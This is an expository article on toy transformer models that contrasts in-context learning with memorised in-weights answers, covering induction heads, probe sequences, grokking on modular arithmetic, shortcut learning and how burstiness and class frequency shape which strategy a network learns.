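# Toy models of in-context learning and memorised shortcuts in transformers

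## Transformers, stored answers and answers read from the context

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to get an answer from examples in its current input, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). In-weights learning instead uses associations that training stored in those weights. The two are hard to tell apart when they produce the same output. Given the sequence "A 7, B 3, C 9, B ?", a model can answer 3 because 3 followed B earlier in the sequence, or because B went with 3 in thousands of training sequences. In the second case, the pairs before the final B make no difference to the answer.

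Researchers study the difference in toy models, which are small transformers (the network design behind today's large language models) trained on artificial sequences whose regularities the experimenter controls. They test these models with probe sequences, built so that different strategies give different answers. In "A 7, B 8, C 9, B ?", for example, copying from the context gives 8 and the stored association gives 3. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) contrasts in-weights learning, which is slow and needs many examples, with in-context learning, which picks up a new concept from a few. Later toy studies adopted these terms. In the paper's training data, each class of image always has the same label, and the class being asked about often appears earlier in the same sequence. Either strategy can therefore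 give the right answer during training, and only the probe sequences distinguish them.

Throughout the mathematics, K is the number of distinct items or tasks in training, N is the length of the context, L is the number of possible labels, and D is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent tokens.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and letters and digits in the example above. It turns each token into a vector of D numbers, called the token's embedding, and combines this with information about the token's position. Each position in the sequence then has one vector. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They treat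 it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and later layers can read whatever earlier layers wrote. A layer can write into a subspace (a set of directions) that the token's embedding doesn't use, so that the vector holds both the old information and the new.

Attention moves information from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j up to and including i, then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

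aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ), with the sum running over all positions m ≤ i.

The head averages the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ, multiplies the result by one more matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position i. The dot product of a query and a key is large when the two vectors point the same way. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and values determine what information it moves to position i.

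Most transformers follow each attention layer with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Some toy models leave it out. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (Reddy, 2023) uses two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single MLP that acts as a classifier.

The last stage turns the final vector into a probability for each possible answer. The training loss is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. With L = 32 labels, an even guess gives a loss of about 3.5, and a probability of 0.99 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.01. Gradient descent changes all the weights in small steps that lower the average loss. The loss depends only on p, so different computations that give the same p have the same loss. In Reddy's task, at least one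 item in the context always belongs to the same class as the item to be labelled, and each class always has the same label in the ordinary training sequences. A network can therefore reach zero loss either by copying the label from the context or by storing each class's label in its weights.

Even a transformer with no layers can store simple answers. The one Elhage and colleagues consider maps each token's embedding directly to a prediction, and it can learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows a given token. Larger transformers also contain this direct path, which helps them predict common pairs such as "Obama" after "Barack".

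### Why toys use random vectors as tokens

In many of these experiments the tokens are lists of random numbers. Reddy draws each of the D components of an item or a label from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/D, and sets D = 63. Each vector then has a length close to 1, so its dot product with itself is close to 1 too. Its dot product with another random vector is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√63, or about 0.13. A chance overlap of 0.5 would be about four standard deviations from the mean, so a true match stands out when an attention head compares one query with the handful of keys in a context.

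Near-orthogonal vectors, which are almost at right angles to each other, can also outnumber the dimensions of their space. At most 63 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in 63 dimensions, yet Reddy trains networks on as many as 1,024 classes of item. Items in the same class differ slightly in this task, but at the usual noise setting two of them still have a dot product of about 0.99.

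A clear match does not by itself produce focused attention, so much of what a head has to learn is to multiply its scores by a large factor. If one of the seven tokens in the sequence "A 7, B 3, C 9, B" scores 1 and the other six score 0, the formula above gives the match only 31 per cent of the attention. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises this to more than 99 per cent, even allowing for the random overlaps.

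The same geometry gives a simple picture of a stored answer. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of products that each tie one input vector to one output vector. Write u for the vectors of the letters and v for those of the digits. A matrix that stores the three pairs of the example is

W = v(3)u(B)ᵀ + v(7)u(A)ᵀ + v(9)u(C)ᵀ.

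Multiplying W by u(B) gives v(3) times u(B)·u(B), which is about 1, plus v(7) and v(9) times overlaps that are close to 0. The result is v(3) with a little noise. Bietti and colleagues show that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with the embeddings held fixed, produces a matrix of this form plus a remnant of the random starting weights. Theorists often simplify further. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), for example, assumes that the overlaps between different embeddings are exactly zero.

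A second advantage of random vectors is that they have no meaning. No item resembles another, so a network cannot guess an item's label from the label of a similar one, and the experimenter can test it on new vectors that it cannot have stored. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) describe this as a symmetry in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. The rule "return the token that followed this one earlier" solves both "ab…a → b" and "uv…u → v", and it still works after any consistent relabelling of the vocabulary, whereas a stored association still works only if the relabelling keeps the stored partners together.

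Bietti and colleagues freeze their embeddings at random values because learning representations may involve complicated dynamics of its own. A toy model with frozen embeddings leaves out how a language model learns to give related words related vectors.

### The induction head

One attention layer cannot, in general, complete "A 7, B 3, C 9, B ?" by copying the 3. To do so, the attention head at the final B must attend to the position that holds the 3. In a single layer, the key at that position depends only on the 3 and its position, not on the B before it. The head could match the final B with the earlier B, but then it would retrieve a B instead of the 3.

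An induction head is a circuit of two attention heads, in successive layers, that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Reddy breaks the operation into four steps:

1. In the first layer each token attends to the token immediately before it, using position alone. The 3 attends to the earlier B.
2. The first head writes the content of that B into the residual stream at the position of the 3. It writes into a subspace at right angles to the content of the 3, which Reddy calls a buffer. The position now holds a 3 together with a record that B came before it.
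3. In the second layer the head compares the content of the final B with the buffers at the other positions. The buffer at 7 holds A, the one at C holds 3, the one at 9 holds C. Only the buffer at 3 holds B.
4. The second head copies the content of the 3 to the final position, where the output stage turns it into a prediction.

None of these steps uses a stored link between B and 3, so the circuit works equally well on a pair that never occurred in training.

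Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in two-layer, attention-only language models. In the one-layer models they analysed first, many heads also copied, but crudely, raising the probability of an earlier token wherever stored statistics made it a plausible next word. In two-layer models, the copying no longer depended on such statistics. In the model the researchers examined most closely, one first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads built their keys from its output.

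Elhage and colleagues' hardest test used a series of random tokens repeated three times. Knowledge of English could not help with such a string, yet the second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous copy of the current one. The researchers also multiplied out the weights and found the eigenvalue pattern expected of matrices that match a token with itself and copy it, although they regarded this as an imperfect measure of copying. The random-token test is better evidence because it rules out the obvious alternative explanation. It shows that the circuit exists in small trained models. Other two-layer models they examined had a more elaborate version, with a head that reaches further back than the previous token.

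Later analysis confirmed that the circuit is compact. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal copying task and found that just three dimensions of weight space account for the induction head's emergence. Induction heads also appear throughout large language models. A toy model trained on random processes can develop a statistical induction head, which averages over all earlier matches instead of copying from one.

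### Three strategies that often go by two names

Besides recalling a stored answer or copying one from the context, a transformer can use the context to choose between stored answers. Suppose training sequences come from two codebooks. The common one pairs A with 7, B with 3 and C with 9, and the rarer one pairs A with 2, B with 5 and C with 1. A model could ignore the context and always give B its most frequent partner, 3. It could use the context to recognise which codebook applies, then recall B's partner from its weights. Or it could copy B's partner from an earlier pair in the context, as an induction head does, without using either stored codebook.

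| Probe sequence | Look up a stored answer | Recognise a stored codebook | Work it out from the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 7, B 3, C 9, B ? | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A 2, B 5, C 1, B ? | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A 2, C 1, B ? | 3 | 5 | no basis for an answer |
| A 4, B 8, C 6, B ? | 3 | 3 or 5 | 8 |

Recognition has an advantage in the third row, where B has not yet appeared. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) makes the same point about Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Recognising which of K familiar chains produced a sequence takes fewer observations than estimating the chain's transition probabilities from scratch, but the network has to hold all K sets of probabilities in its weights. It also needs an internal summary of which chain it is seeing, called a task vector. In the fourth row,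 recognition fails because the codebook is new, however many of its pairs the context contains.

For language models, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "task recognition", in which a model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, from "task learning", in which it learns a new mapping from them. A model that sees film reviews followed by the words "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task as sentiment classification even when the labels are wrong. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) calls recognition "task retrieval", and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads.

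Papers differ on whether recognition counts as in-context learning. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) would apply the term to any distribution of sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions, which includes recognition. The usual in-context test in item–label experiments is stricter. It gives new items arbitrary labels, so a model can pass only by using the pairs in the context. A network said to "learn in context" may therefore handle new tasks or fail on all of them, and the test in the table's last row helps tell which.

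The boundaries are not perfectly sharp either. Pan and colleagues concede that a large model might handle an apparently new mapping by relating it to concepts from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. There are also strategies beyond these three. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on pictures of handwritten characters and found a hybrid strategy. If training has tied B to 3, their networks would answer "A 3, C 7, B ?" with 3, because 3 is among the labels in the context, even though it is paired with A. With no 3 in the context, they did little better than chance. A test that only checks whether the model ignores the context would have missed this use of stored knowledge.

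### When storing the answer is a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that lowers the training loss but fails when the test data break the regularity it relies on. The idea comes from work on image recognition and other applied systems. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, because the moons were smaller. Test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images cannot distinguish between these rules, and Geirhos and colleagues write that which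 one is intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

Whether a memorised answer counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, make this precise with a task in which the best possible predictions are known. Each sequence consists of noisy examples of a linear function from a fixed set of K functions. If only those K functions will ever appear, the best method is to average them, giving more weight to the ones that fit the examples so far. This memorising predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks, and the training objective pushes the network towards it. For new functions drawn from the wider distribution that supplied the original K, the best method is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line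 to noisy data, which is the generalising predictor in this task.

A network that matches the memorising predictor has done what its training rewarded. Memorising is the right solution if the test draws on the same K functions, and ridge regression is better only if the test includes new ones.

Copying can also be a shortcut by the same definition. An induction head works only if the current item appeared earlier in the sequence. A network that has learned only this mechanism cannot answer "A 7, C 9, B ?", no matter how often B appeared with 3 in training.

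## Earlier toy models in interpretability and learning theory

Before transformers existed, meta-learning researchers kept networks from relying on stored answers by changing the answers from one training sequence to the next. In meta-learning, or "learning to learn", a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

### Labels that change in every episode

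Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, trained a network on sequences called episodes. For each episode, they picked five characters from Omniglot, a collection of more than 1,600 handwritten characters, and assigned them random labels. The network saw one image at a time and had to guess its label, then received the correct label with the next image. Storing a character's label in the weights didn't help, since the label would usually be different in a later episode. The network instead had an external memory, which it searched by similarity, much as an attention head searches its context.

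After 100,000 training episodes, Santoro and colleagues tested the network on characters it had never seen, with no further training. It labelled 82.8 per cent of images correctly the second time a character appeared and 98.1 per cent the tenth time. A feedforward network stayed close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The memory network scored 36.4 per cent on a character's first appearance, before the episode had revealed its label. The researchers attributed this to elimination, because a character that matches nothing in memory probably has an unused label. A score above chance is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned which label goes with a particular character.

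Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, examined what happens without the reshuffling. They gave each Omniglot character one permanent label and trained with MAML, a method that adapts a network's weights to each new task with a few steps of gradient descent. On new characters, with 20 classes and one example of each, accuracy was 7.8 per cent, against 5 per cent for guessing. The network had learned to label the training characters without using the examples. When Yin and colleagues penalised the information held in the weights, accuracy rose to 83.3 per cent. The same failure occurred in a method that uses the examples without changing its weights, which is closer to in-context learning.

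In another of their experiments, on judging the orientation of objects, the networks that memorised had a lower training error than those that used the examples, so choosing between them by training error would have led to the wrong choice. However, fixed labels don't make memorising inevitable. In one set of experiments in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020), all the MAML models reached 98 per cent on the test set even with fixed labels, provided training stopped early.

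Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to transformers in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They found transitions between networks that generalise, memorise or fail to train at all, depending on model size, the number of tasks and the details of optimisation. Item–label experiments such as those of Chan and colleagues keep the few-shot format but reassign the labels during testing rather than ordinary training.

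### Recognising a source and fitting a function

Language models receive no such training in episodes, yet they can learn from examples in a prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the ability comes from predicting coherent documents. In their model, each document has a hidden "concept" θ, such as the usual format of a short biography, and a good predictor of the next word has to infer it. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states are invisible and emit the tokens that the reader sees. With a finite set of concepts, the ideal prediction is

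p(output | prompt) = Σ_θ p(output | prompt, θ) · p(θ | prompt).

Each concept implies a prediction, which is weighted by the concept's probability given the prompt. If each example is typically twice as likely under the right concept as under a wrong one, ten examples cut the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000.

Prompts don't look like documents. A biography that has just given someone's nationality usually goes on to an occupation, whereas a prompt made of name–nationality pairs moves on to another person's name. Every such join between examples adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that the ideal predictor still identifies the right concept if the evidence inside each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more of that evidence.

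"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested its theory on GINC, a synthetic dataset of about 10 million tokens generated from five hidden Markov models. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It stayed flat after training on a single concept, and in-context learning also failed after training on random transitions. Attention was not essential. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of the longest length tested, an LSTM, which reads a sequence one token at a time without attention, reached 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a 16-layer transformer.

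In-context learning also failed on prompts from five new concepts. These networks had learned recognition, which means choosing between stored answers. The theory assumes this too, since it requires the prompt's concept to be one of those in training. Later papers kept the setting but explained the mechanism differently. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) describes the prediction as kernel regression, an average over the examples weighted by their similarity to the query. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses GINC to study when a task vector forms.

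By contrast, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, found that a transformer could perform well on new tasks. Each sequence contained pairs (x, y) with y = w·x, where x was a random list of 20 numbers and w was a random weight vector that changed with every sequence. The transformer had to predict each y from the pairs before it. Twenty examples are enough to determine w exactly, so least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, then makes no error. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.

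Garg and colleagues argued that their network had not simply memorised weight vectors. It was trained on 32 million of them, but random vectors in 20 dimensions lie so far apart that even the closest of these to a new vector would give an error of about 0.2. They then trained the network on only 10,000 vectors, the best of which would give an error of about 0.5, and it still did nearly as well as before. The network must therefore have been computing something from the examples, although it had not learned least squares in full generality. Scaling the inputs by three raised the error after 40 examples to 0.58, whereas scaling the weights by three raised it only to 0.028.

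Later work adopted two features of this experiment. The first is comparing a network's output with that of the best possible predictor. The second is the cap on K, which Garg and colleagues used in a side test. Raventós and colleagues made it the main variable in their regression with a finite set of tasks.

### Delayed generalisation in modular arithmetic

Other work studies networks that memorise first and generalise much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn its properties only from the equations. Because the input contained no worked examples, both a memorised table and a general rule would have to be stored in the weights, so the experiment compares two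 kinds of in-weights learning.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of a division table. It answered the training equations almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do the same on the other half, with little sign of progress before step 100,000. They named this delayed generalisation "grokking". Smaller training sets made the delay longer. Weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other interventions.

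Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer trained on 30 per cent of all sums modulo 113, and it added numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. The embedding places a at the angle 2πka/113, as a cosine and a sine, for each of a few whole numbers k, the frequencies. It does the same for b.
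2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b, using identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output stage computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up the results for five frequencies. The five waves all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

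Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn of the circle leads back to 0. To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues removed all the other frequencies from the output, and the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

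Knowing the algorithm made it possible to measure its growth during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those five are removed. Removing them barely affects a memorised table, which is spread over all frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means the network has come to depend on the general algorithm.

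For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped suddenly only after that, while weight decay was removing the memorised solution. Nanda and colleagues could see the gradual change before the drop only in retrospect, because their measures require the finished network's frequencies, and they could not predict when the drop would come.

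*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that different training settings produce different circuits for modular addition, and proposes a more abstract algorithm that they share. Measures used for one operation also don't automatically carry over to another. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) uses different indicators for addition and multiplication. Grokking is more widespread than the first experiments suggested. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*.

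The role of weight decay is less settled than the three-phase account suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without it or some other regularisation, yet Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Toy studies of in-context learning could adopt this work's practice of tracking each mechanism separately, since a network can switch from one mechanism to another while its loss stays flat.

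### Modular arithmetic from examples

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, combined the two lines of work. Their tasks are functions z = ax + by modulo 29, and a sequence consists of up to N = 32 triples x, y, z that share the same a and b. The network isn't given a and b, so it must infer the function from the triples. The researchers trained the network on K of the 29² = 841 possible functions and also held out some (x, y) pairs, so they could test it in four settings, on familiar or new functions with familiar or new pairs.

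With few training functions, the networks could at best handle new pairs for those same functions. From about K = 256 training functions, a six-layer transformer could also solve functions it had never seen, while its accuracy on the training functions declined. At K = 256, its ability to solve new functions rose and then faded during training, which He and colleagues attribute to competition between memorising and generalising circuits, whereas a four-layer network kept the ability. Solving new functions required at least two layers.

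The successful networks used two methods. Suppose a = b = 6 and the context contains x = 2, y = 3, z = 1. The query x = 4, y = 6 is twice the example, so its answer is twice 1, or 2. He and colleagues call this ratio matching, and one example is enough to answer only about one query in thirty. If the context also contains x = 1, y = 0, z = 6, a network can answer the query x = 5, y = 6 by doubling the first example and adding the second, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. This is modular regression, and it can answer any query once the context contains two examples that are not multiples of each other. The four-layer network moved from ratio matching to modular regression as examples accumulated and was almost perfect after about ten. The two-layer network continued to use ratio matching. The term "in-context learning" can therefore refer to different algorithms in the same network, depending on the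 length of the context.

The threshold of 256 applies to training in which every batch contained all the training functions in equal numbers. According to He and colleagues, the network learned none of these functions with ordinary random sampling.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that computes the same states as an automaton, with a depth that grows more slowly than the number of inputs, N. A shortcut in this sense need not be a fault. An automaton is a machine with a finite set of states that updates its state with each input. The paper's simplest example tracks parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, by flipping a bit at every 1. Updating the state one input at a time takes N steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually much smaller than N.

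By this definition, a shortcut gives the correct answer for every sequence of length N. A shortcut with depth proportional to log N always exists, because a network can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. For many automata, a constant depth is enough. Parity needs one layer. Attention spread evenly over the inputs measures how many 1s there are, and the MLP converts the count to odd or even.

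Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on test sequences from the training distribution. On parity, accuracy dropped when they changed the proportion of 1s or lengthened the sequences, while an LSTM remained perfectly accurate. They attribute the drop to the MLP having learned parity only for the counts of 1s that were common in training. When they trained the transformer to write out intermediate states and favour recent ones, it solved the task step by step and recovered its accuracy.

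Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut partly by its failure outside the training distribution, as when a classifier recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Their definition does not involve depth or speed. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitting rules, which already fail on new data from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues discuss how this definition differs from their own and conclude that a partly learned shortcut in their sense can become a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, as happened with parity.

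Under this scheme, a network that has memorised Power and colleagues' equations is overfitting, because it fails on other equations drawn at random from the same table. Yin and colleagues' fixed-label networks learned a shortcut, because they could label new drawings of familiar characters and failed only on unfamiliar characters.

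## Item–label experiments: telling the two apart and varying the data

Item–label experiments deliberately keep the labels fixed, as they were in Yin and colleagues' failed runs. They also put a matching example in the context, so a network can succeed either by recalling the label or by copying it from that example. Researchers then use probe sequences to find out which strategy the network has learned.

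### The task and its three probes

A sequence consists of N items, each followed by its label, and then a query item whose label the network has to predict:

x₁, ℓ₁, x₂, ℓ₂, …, x_N, ℓ_N, x_query, ?

The items belong to K classes, such as the characters of various alphabets, and items of the same class can differ slightly. Each class has one of L labels and normally keeps that label throughout training. In most or all training sequences, at least one of the N items comes from the query's class.

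Three probes separate recall from copying:

- The new-item probe uses classes that the network has never seen and gives them arbitrary labels for that one sequence. Only the context contains the answer.
- The absent-item probe asks about a familiar class that doesn't appear in the context. Only the weights contain the answer.
- The swapped-label probe uses familiar classes but moves their labels around, so the label in the context contradicts the stored one. The score is the share of sequences in which the network gives the label from the context.

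Take L = 32 and N = 8, the values that Reddy uses, and let all eight labels in the context be different. In the swapped-label probe, the experimenter shuffles the usual labels of the eight items so that none keeps its own. Idealised strategies would then have the following accuracies:

| Strategy | New items, arbitrary labels | Familiar item, absent from context | Familiar items, swapped labels |
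|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser: gives the stored label | 1/32 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier: picks any label in the context | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Induction head: copies the matching item's label | 1 | 1/32 | 1 |
| Hybrid: gives the stored label if it is in the context, otherwise picks any label there | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Induction head, with stored labels when nothing matches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stored labels, with an induction head for unfamiliar items | 1 | 1 | 0 |

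The copier scores 1/32 in the middle column by chance. The query's class is not in the context, but many classes share each label, so the right label is there a quarter of the time. The copier picks one of the eight labels in the context, so it is right with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, the same as guessing. An induction head finds no match and does no better.

### Why two probes are not enough

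Most experiments report only the new-item and absent-item probes. These distinguish a pure memoriser from a pure induction head, but they don't separate the networks in the last two rows of the table, which can do what both probes require and have identical scores. Those two networks differ in what they do when the stored label and the context disagree, and only the swapped-label probe tests that.

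The hybrid strategy is harder to detect. Singh and colleagues found it in networks trained on 12,800 classes, each with its own label, with only two item–label pairs in the context. By the end of training, the networks were right 98.7 per cent of the time when the correct label was in the context but paired with the wrong item. They needed that label to be present and could no longer use arbitrary labels, so on the two usual probes they would seem to have learned almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the context, the networks gave the stored label almost every time.

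The copier can also be mistaken for a weak in-context learner, because its score of 1/8 on new items is four times the chance level. An induction head that worked on about one sequence in ten, and guessed evenly among all the labels on the others, would also score 1/8 on both the new-item and the swapped-label probes. Its mistakes would be different, because the copier's wrong answers always come from the context, while only 7 of the 31 wrong labels the induction head could guess are in the context. Reddy therefore also records how often the network gives any label from the context, and finds that networks learn to pick one of these labels at random before they learn to match items.

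Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, designed a probe for copying in language models rather than in the toy task. They fine-tuned (trained further) four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks, with up to five worked examples in each prompt. For the probe, they put a paraphrase of the query sentence among the examples, then shuffled the translations so that no sentence kept its own. A model that matches inputs should give the translation now paired with the paraphrase. The copy score measures how closely the output resembles any of the other translations in the prompt.

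In the toy task, this is the swapped-label probe, scored by how often the model gives one of the other seven labels. An induction head would never do so, and the copier would do so 7/8 of the time. The memoriser would do so every time, because the shuffle leaves the query's usual label in the context beside another item. The translation score has the same weakness. A model that ignores the examples and translates well will produce something close to the correct translation, which is one of the "other" translations in the prompt. In the toy task, counting only labels that are neither beside the matching item nor stored for the query fixes this. The copier then scores 3/4, and every other strategy in the table scores 0.

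Malu and colleagues print an example of a model copying from its prompt. Asked to translate into Tamil a sentence about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report, the model returned, word for word, the translation of another sentence in the prompt, about a fire at Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences share only the word "Iraq". The researchers had fine-tuned this model on prompts whose examples were always the ones most similar to the query. Such training raised the copy score and weakened in-weights learning. If every example in a prompt is relevant, a model gains little by checking which one matches. Training with random examples, on the other hand, steadily reduced the model's use of context. A mixture of random prompts, similar prompts, and prompts with one similar example among random ones worked best.

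### Burstiness and the number of classes

Chan and colleagues included irrelevant examples in all their training sequences. Each sequence had N = 8 labelled Omniglot characters followed by a query character. An image encoder turned each drawing into a vector of 64 numbers, and a 12-layer transformer processed the sequence. In most of their experiments, every class had its own label, so L = K.

Some of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the query's class appeared three times in the context. A second class also appeared three times, so the network couldn't find the answer just by picking the most common label. A network that ignored the query and always gave one of the two repeated labels would still be right half the time. In the non-bursty sequences, all the characters were random draws, so with 1,600 classes the query's class would appear in the context only about once in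 200 sequences. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that burstiness in this sense makes some pairs more common within a sequence without changing their overall frequency.

To measure in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the network four drawings of each of two new characters, one labelled 0 and the other 1, and then asked it to label another drawing of one of them. The network could still output any of its labels, but the score compared only its outputs for 0 and 1, so chance was 1/2. With this scoring, a network that copies a label from the context without matching the drawings cannot beat chance, but a network can score well while giving most of the probability to a label that isn't in the context. For the absent-item probe, the researchers compared the outputs for all the labels, and chance was usually 1/1,600.

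Raising the share of bursty sequences increased in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. In some runs, the balance also shifted towards in-weights learning as training continued. With 90 per cent of sequences bursty, Chan and colleagues increased the number of classes, K, from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters. In-context accuracy rose with each increase, and in-weights accuracy fell. They concluded that in-context learning needs both burstiness and a large number of classes.

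The network sees each class less often when there are more of them, a sixteenth as often with 1,600 classes as with 100. This can explain some of the difference but not the whole of it, because the network with 1,600 classes learned their labels much more slowly even when Chan and colleagues compared networks after the same number of exposures to each class. The step to 12,800 classes adds another complication, because some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip. The enlarged dataset can therefore contain two classes with identical images and different labels, so storing one label for such an image no longer works.

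### Several labels and several drawings per class

The researchers also tested that last effect directly by giving each class several possible labels. For each sequence, they picked one of a class's labels at random and used it throughout. The more labels a class had, the stronger in-context learning became. They compare this to words with several meanings, which usually keep one meaning within a passage.

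Unlike the other changes, this one limits how well memorisation can do during training. With two equally likely labels per class, a memoriser can be right only half the time, and its loss cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. A network that copies the matching label has no such limit on bursty sequences. The two strategies are therefore no longer equally good during training, which makes it less surprising that in-context learning benefits.

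Variation within a class makes both strategies harder. In the easiest condition, each class consisted of a single image. Chan and colleagues then added increasing amounts of random noise to the pixels, and in the hardest condition they used all 20 drawings of each character, each by a different person. To their surprise, more variation tended to increase in-context learning and reduce in-weights learning. They concluded that variation hampers storing labels more than it hampers matching items. The full set of drawings was hard enough to limit accuracy on both probes.

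To check whether the networks could have used some memory of the test characters, Chan and colleagues repeated the in-context test on characters from the training set, again with 0 and 1 as arbitrary labels. Accuracy was only slightly higher than on new characters. The labels 0 and 1 had belonged to particular characters during training, but this should have made the test harder, because the networks had to override those associations.

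### Common and rare classes together

In all these experiments, in-context and in-weights learning traded off against each other. Chan and colleagues reasoned that a network might acquire both if some classes were common enough to memorise while most were too rare, so they drew the classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the r-th most common class is proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, all classes are equally common. When α is 1 and there are 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of the draws.

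With α = 0, the networks had high in-context accuracy and no in-weights learning. Increasing the exponent α reduced in-context learning and improved in-weights learning of the ten most common classes. Near α = 1, both were high. At α = 3, where three classes account for 97 per cent of the data, in-weights accuracy on the ten most common classes fell again. The networks did not memorise the rarer classes at any exponent.

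Word frequencies in many languages also follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of about 1. Chan and colleagues call the match an intriguing coincidence and warn that the best exponent may change with the training set-up.

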